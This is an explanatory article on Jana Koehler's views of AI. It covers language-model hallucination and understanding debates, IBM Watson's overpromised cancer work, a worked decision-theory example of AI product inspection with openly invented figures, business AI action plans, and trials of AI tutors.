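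Later models know more, but not all of them decline to answer more often. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts a point for each error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 53% of the questions right and 41% wrong. Both tests use hard questions and don't let the model search the web, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The figures are about a year old.

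### Pattern learning or understanding?

Hallucinations are one reason some researchers deny that language models understand anything. The best-known version of this view comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who called the models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They argue, according to a conference handout from Universität Mainz (2025), that language models connect words and sentences by probability without regard to meaning. The models would therefore be limited to their training data and repeat its contents with some randomness.

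Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects this on mathematical grounds. In a panel discussion reported in SciLogs' *The Dawn of Generative AI*, he said that the more advanced models show "some level of composition", meaning that they combine skills in new ways. The idea behind his argument is that a training text cannot include an example of every combination of skills. A list of 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or spotting a fallacy, allows about 8 trillion combinations of five, but a text of 20 trillion words contains at most 400 billion separate passages of 50 words. A model that succeeds with randomly chosen combinations must therefore usually be doing something other than repeating a passage.

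The dispute is partly about the word "understand". At the briefing, Franke distinguished four theories of language understanding, and language models do much better under some than others.

| Theory | What understanding a sentence requires | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Knowing the contexts in which its words occur | Have long had this, according to Franke |
| Referential | Connecting it with the part of the world it describes | Franke thinks training on images and video could achieve this |
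| Inferential | Drawing the conclusions that follow from it | Weak in 2025, according to Hoos and Hahn; by 2026 able to write long proofs that Lean accepts |
| Use | Using it in dealings with others and being bound by it | Franke sees no direct path from current methods |

Holger Hoos, professor of AI methodology in Aachen, made the strongest claim about inference at the briefing. He called GPT-5 very bad at logical reasoning compared with people, and saw no way that scaling or gradual improvement could ever give language models this ability. He argued that their method is statistical, whereas showing that a program is correct requires rules of inference. Specialised logical systems already far surpass teams of human experts at such work, and engineers rely on them to verify the chips on which GPT-5 runs. Three months later Hahn said that today's neural networks could not systematically apply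 logical rules or handle nested arguments like those in a liability case. In January 2026 he was still calling for a fundamental improvement of language models, according to Saarland University's *Article in the Saarbrücker Zeitung about the potential of errors* (2026).

A formal proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a very long and deeply nested application of logical rules, so Hahn's statement no longer holds in this general form. Hoos's forecast has also held up poorly, although he was speaking of scaling and gradual improvement, and the proof alone does not show how much of the success is due to them. He is still right that a statistical system gives no guarantee by itself, since the guarantee here comes from Lean, which is logic-based AI. Franke had expected scientists to prefer a logical system that uses suggestions from a neural network. Here the neural network devised the proof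 and the logical system checked it, much as Koehler's team used a separate program to check its solvers' cable orders.

The proof also counts against the claim that models only repeat their data, since nobody had a proof for them to repeat. It does not show how flexibly models learn. Franke suggested testing this with a new chess piece. Researchers had trained a small language model on sequences of chess moves and found that it had learned to represent positions and legal moves. Franke said that a person who knows chess can learn how an invented piece moves from two or three examples, but that such a model would need almost complete retraining.

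Suppose the piece can move from d4 to e7, g5 or c1. Someone who sees the rule, three squares in one direction and one to the side, will know that it can reach b4 and d2 from a1. Hagendorff doubted that this would defeat a large language model, because learning from a few examples is one of the abilities that appeared as models grew. ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen since then, which supports his view. This piece already exists in chess variants, so a fair test would need a stranger one. The model should also follow the rule when the board has an unusual shape or the squares have different names.

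Hagendorff compared people and language models to birds and aeroplanes, which fly by completely different mechanisms. He considers it enough that a system solves the problem, but a theory of use sets a further condition. Franke's example was a guest who promises to come to a barbecue and stays away. The host can complain because the promise bound the guest to come. A language model can write the same promise perfectly and explain why the host is annoyed, but Franke doubts that more text would teach it to be bound by what it writes. He thinks this would take data about social interaction in which the system itself takes part, and nobody has yet worked out how to record that the way we record images or sound.

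## What does she say about hype and about AI in companies?

In 1996 Koehler sat on a conference panel in Edinburgh with John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence" about forty years earlier. She remembers him saying that, given the name's effect on the field, he should perhaps not have proposed it. He and his colleagues had discussed two candidates, "complex computer applications" and "artificial intelligence". Nobody thought the first did the new field justice, and they were young and wanted an exciting name.

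Koehler notes in her 2020 chapter that she recorded this passage from memory. She doesn't say when she wrote it down, and McCarthy was looking back over four decades, so his exact words are uncertain. She also doesn't say which effects of the name he regretted. One was probably that customers who buy "artificial intelligence" may assume it can learn any job, as an intelligent person could, instead of asking what it does, as they would with a "complex computer application".

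### From a quiz show to cancer care

Koehler writes that AI has many successful uses, but her main argument against inflated expectations is that the same technologies may do much worse in other applications. Benefit and risk depend on both the technology and its context, so a company can assess them only for a particular application.

Her example is Watson, a question-answering system built by her former employer IBM. In 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which the host reads an answer and the contestants supply the question. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reports that about 15 million people watched, and that AI experts called the win even more extraordinary than the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Koehler credits Watson's victories with starting the current interest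 in AI.

IBM then took Watson into medicine. Koehler cites Strickland (2019), who reports in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* that Watson had trouble making sense of medical text in many of the applications IBM tried. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Strickland that language systems had improved greatly in five years but were "still incredibly worse than humans". He said they could not deal with ambiguity in medical documents and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice. But he thought they could help the health system without fully understanding what they read.

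Mark Kris, who led the work with Watson at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, said in a 2019 interview that the information that makes doctors change a treatment may not be the main point of the article they find it in (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2021). For example, a study might mainly report that a new drug adds two months of life, and mention near the end that patients with weak kidneys needed half the dose. The remark about the dose matters more to a doctor whose next patient has weak kidneys. Quiz clues are much easier for Watson because each has one short answer that the host already knows.

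The business results were poor as well. According to BigDATAwire, a cancer clinic spent a reported $62 million developing a system with IBM that did not have the major impact IBM had promised. By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M, and IBM's health division was unprofitable despite revenue of nearly $1 billion.

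Watson is a good warning but an imperfect test of Koehler's argument, because the medical product was partly a different system from the one that won the quiz show. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that the product's treatment recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously entered how patients with particular characteristics should be treated. A hospital that expected the quiz-winning system to read the medical literature and draw its own conclusions was therefore relying on Watson's name as much as on the technology. Watson is also a single case, so it cannot show how often success at one task fails to carry over to another.

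### Weighing benefits against risks

Koehler had already written about this problem for companies in *Business Process Innovation with Artificial Intelligence* (Koehler, 2018). She reviews machine learning, decision theory and intelligent search, and discusses how companies can use them to change their processes. She also identifies sources of risk and presents a "blueprint" for quantifying and controlling the operational risk of AI. Operational risk is the danger of losses from the failure of a process, system or person, rather than from, say, a fall in share prices.

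Decision theory has a standard way to compare benefit and risk. For each option, you multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The option with the lowest total is the best on average.

One of the cases that Koehler and Leif Brandes describe in KMU-Magazin (2026) suits this method well. A medical technology company inspected samples of its products by eye and wanted to know how it could use AI image processing to inspect every product. Koehler and Brandes give no figures, so the numbers below are invented. The calculation uses ordinary decision theory rather than the blueprint from 2018.

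The company makes 10,000 parts, of which 1%, or 100, are defective. A manual inspection costs 2 francs and never goes wrong. A defective part that reaches a customer costs 1,000 francs.

- **Samples.** Inspectors check 500 random parts and find about 5 of the 100 defects. The other 95 reach customers.
- **Full inspection.** The image system finds 95 of the 100 defects. It also raises a false alarm for 2% of the 9,900 good parts, which is 198 parts. Inspectors therefore have to check 95 + 198 = 293 parts by hand.
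- **Full inspection after a change.** A new supplier delivers metal with a duller surface. The system now finds only 60 defects and raises as many false alarms as before, so inspectors check 258 parts.

| Method | Manual checks | Defects missed | Expected cost in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 500 | 95 | 96,000 |
| Full inspection | 293 | 5 | 5,586 |
| Full inspection after the change | 258 | 40 | 40,516 |

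Before the change, full inspection saves about 90,000 francs per batch, minus the cost of the system. Suppose a manufacturer of garden chairs has the same error rates but loses only 20 francs per defect. Inspecting samples would cost it 95 × 20 + 1,000 = 2,900 francs and full inspection 5 × 20 + 586 = 686 francs, a saving of only about 2,200 francs per batch. If the system costs 10,000 francs per batch to run, it is well worth buying for the first company but not for the chair manufacturer, although it works equally well for both.

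The third row is an example of concept drift. Nobody at the company would notice the change from the number of alarms, which falls only from 293 to 258. Inspectors could detect it by continuing to check 500 random parts that the system has passed. They would normally find a defect in about one batch in four, but after the change they would find about two per batch. These checks cost another 1,000 francs per batch, which is little compared with the cost of 35 additional defects.

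The company can measure how many defects the system finds, but the calculation also depends on the cost of a defect, which the company has to estimate. For a medical product, that cost may include harm to a patient. A company may therefore reject a system with a low expected cost because its rare failures would be too serious.

### Fifty plans from Swiss organisations

The inspection case is one of more than fifty "AI Action Plans" that participants in Koehler and Brandes's course have written since October 2023. Each plan describes a promising use of AI in the participant's own organisation. A chemical company, for example, wanted to forecast its demand for certain substances so that it could keep smaller stocks, and a farm wanted to plan its crop rotation for higher yields and more biodiversity.

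Several companies looked into chatbots for customer service. Koehler and Brandes consider it important that the chatbot can hand a conversation over to a human adviser when it reaches its limits. This reduces the damage, much as the manual checks do in the factory, provided that the chatbot detects when a handover is needed.

Koehler and Brandes call the potential of AI in companies huge, and write that the business benefit is often directly apparent. Their examples are limited evidence for this, because in most of them an organisation "examined" or "analysed" a possible use, with no measurements of what it earned or saved afterwards. People who enrol in a course on the business value of AI are also more likely than others to have a promising project, and Koehler and Brandes have an interest in the course's success. They acknowledge that many companies are still at an early stage and that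 few use AI for strategic decisions.

They also claim that many of the cases are versions of well-known decision and optimisation problems that researchers have already solved. This is compatible with Koehler's argument about context, because a method carries over from one case to another much better than the description of the problem does. If a wholesaler's delivery routes and a warehouse's picking orders are the same kind of problem, a method that works for one should work for the other. But the wholesaler still has to state its own rules, such as when each customer accepts deliveries, and a mistake in those rules can make the best route useless.

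Koehler has also become more optimistic about AI in small firms. In Hochschule Luzern's *Künstliche Intelligenz und kognitive Systeme für KMU* (2017), she said that large companies could buy AI as software packages, but that Swiss small and medium-sized firms often lacked the money, knowledge and staff to adapt the programs to their needs. By 2026, she and Brandes expected that firms would soon have access to products they could configure with manageable effort and connect to their existing software.

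### Industry, people and the good life

Koehler was also hopeful in February 2019, when she spoke at the ceremony for her new post as head of DFKI. According to DFKI's *News 1_2019* (2019), she said that AI could already be used to build systems that recognise patterns, make decisions and optimise processes. She said industry would use its resources better, and technical solutions would become more flexible and efficient. She wanted DFKI's research to lead to new products, markets and business models that would strengthen the German economy, and to applications "that we can be proud of and that do good in the world".

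She added that "the source of value creation is, and always will be, human". She was speaking at a ceremony and didn't argue for this at length. The statement is still plausible if she meant that people decide what is worth doing. But if she meant that only people contribute valuable new ideas, the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 is a strong counterexample.

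The 2020 chapter ends with a similar hope. It opens and closes with a question from Steven Spielberg's film *Artificial Intelligence*, "But what does it amount to?", which the German version translates as "What do we get out of it?" Koehler answers that we should quite simply make AI a success for the good, flourishing life, but adds that simple things are, as always, especially hard to achieve. Her answer refers to "Better L-AI-fe", the newsletter piece she wrote with Reinhard Karger.

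Her tone in the chapter is sober, and she is more reserved about distant forecasts than about current uses. She cites sceptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubt that general AI will come or think it is very far off. She also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that computers will reach human intelligence around 2045 and that people and machines will then merge. She does not take sides or give a date of her own, and writes only that great challenges remain "until then". She does not blame the media for the hype.

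Koehler calls a walking robot that Boston Dynamics had recently brought to market quite robust, but she considers it an open question whether any application will pay for itself. She notes that how well such machines sell will depend on the rather banal question of how long the battery lasts.

### Does success carry over better now?

General-purpose language models have weakened Koehler's argument about context. IBM's customers had to pay for years of work to adapt Watson from quiz questions to cancer. Today a company can use the same language model to translate a manual, write a program and summarise a contract, without training it again for each task. If it summarises contracts well, there is good reason to expect it to be useful for insurance claims too.

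Whether people benefit from these abilities still varies a great deal, as three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 illustrate. In such trials, chance decides who gets the tutor, so later differences between the groups are unlikely to come from earlier ones.

| Setting | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
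| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | The learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to a tutor in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that this is more than a year of typical progress there. Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that the loss at the university would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The small effect in Tennessee has a simple explanation, since Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that the students seldom used the tutor.

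These trials show that "AI tutors work" is too general a claim to help a school decide. A head teacher in Tennessee who had read only about Sierra Leone would have expected far too much. The trials do not isolate the effect of the setting, however, because the tutors, the students' ages and the measures of success also differed.

Results vary in a similar way within a single company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

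The study measures productivity rather than profit. The assistant was older than ChatGPT, so a current model might achieve more. The weaker workers gained most in this study, whereas in Sierra Leone the stronger students did. If the firm had tested the assistant only on its best agents, it might well have decided not to buy it.
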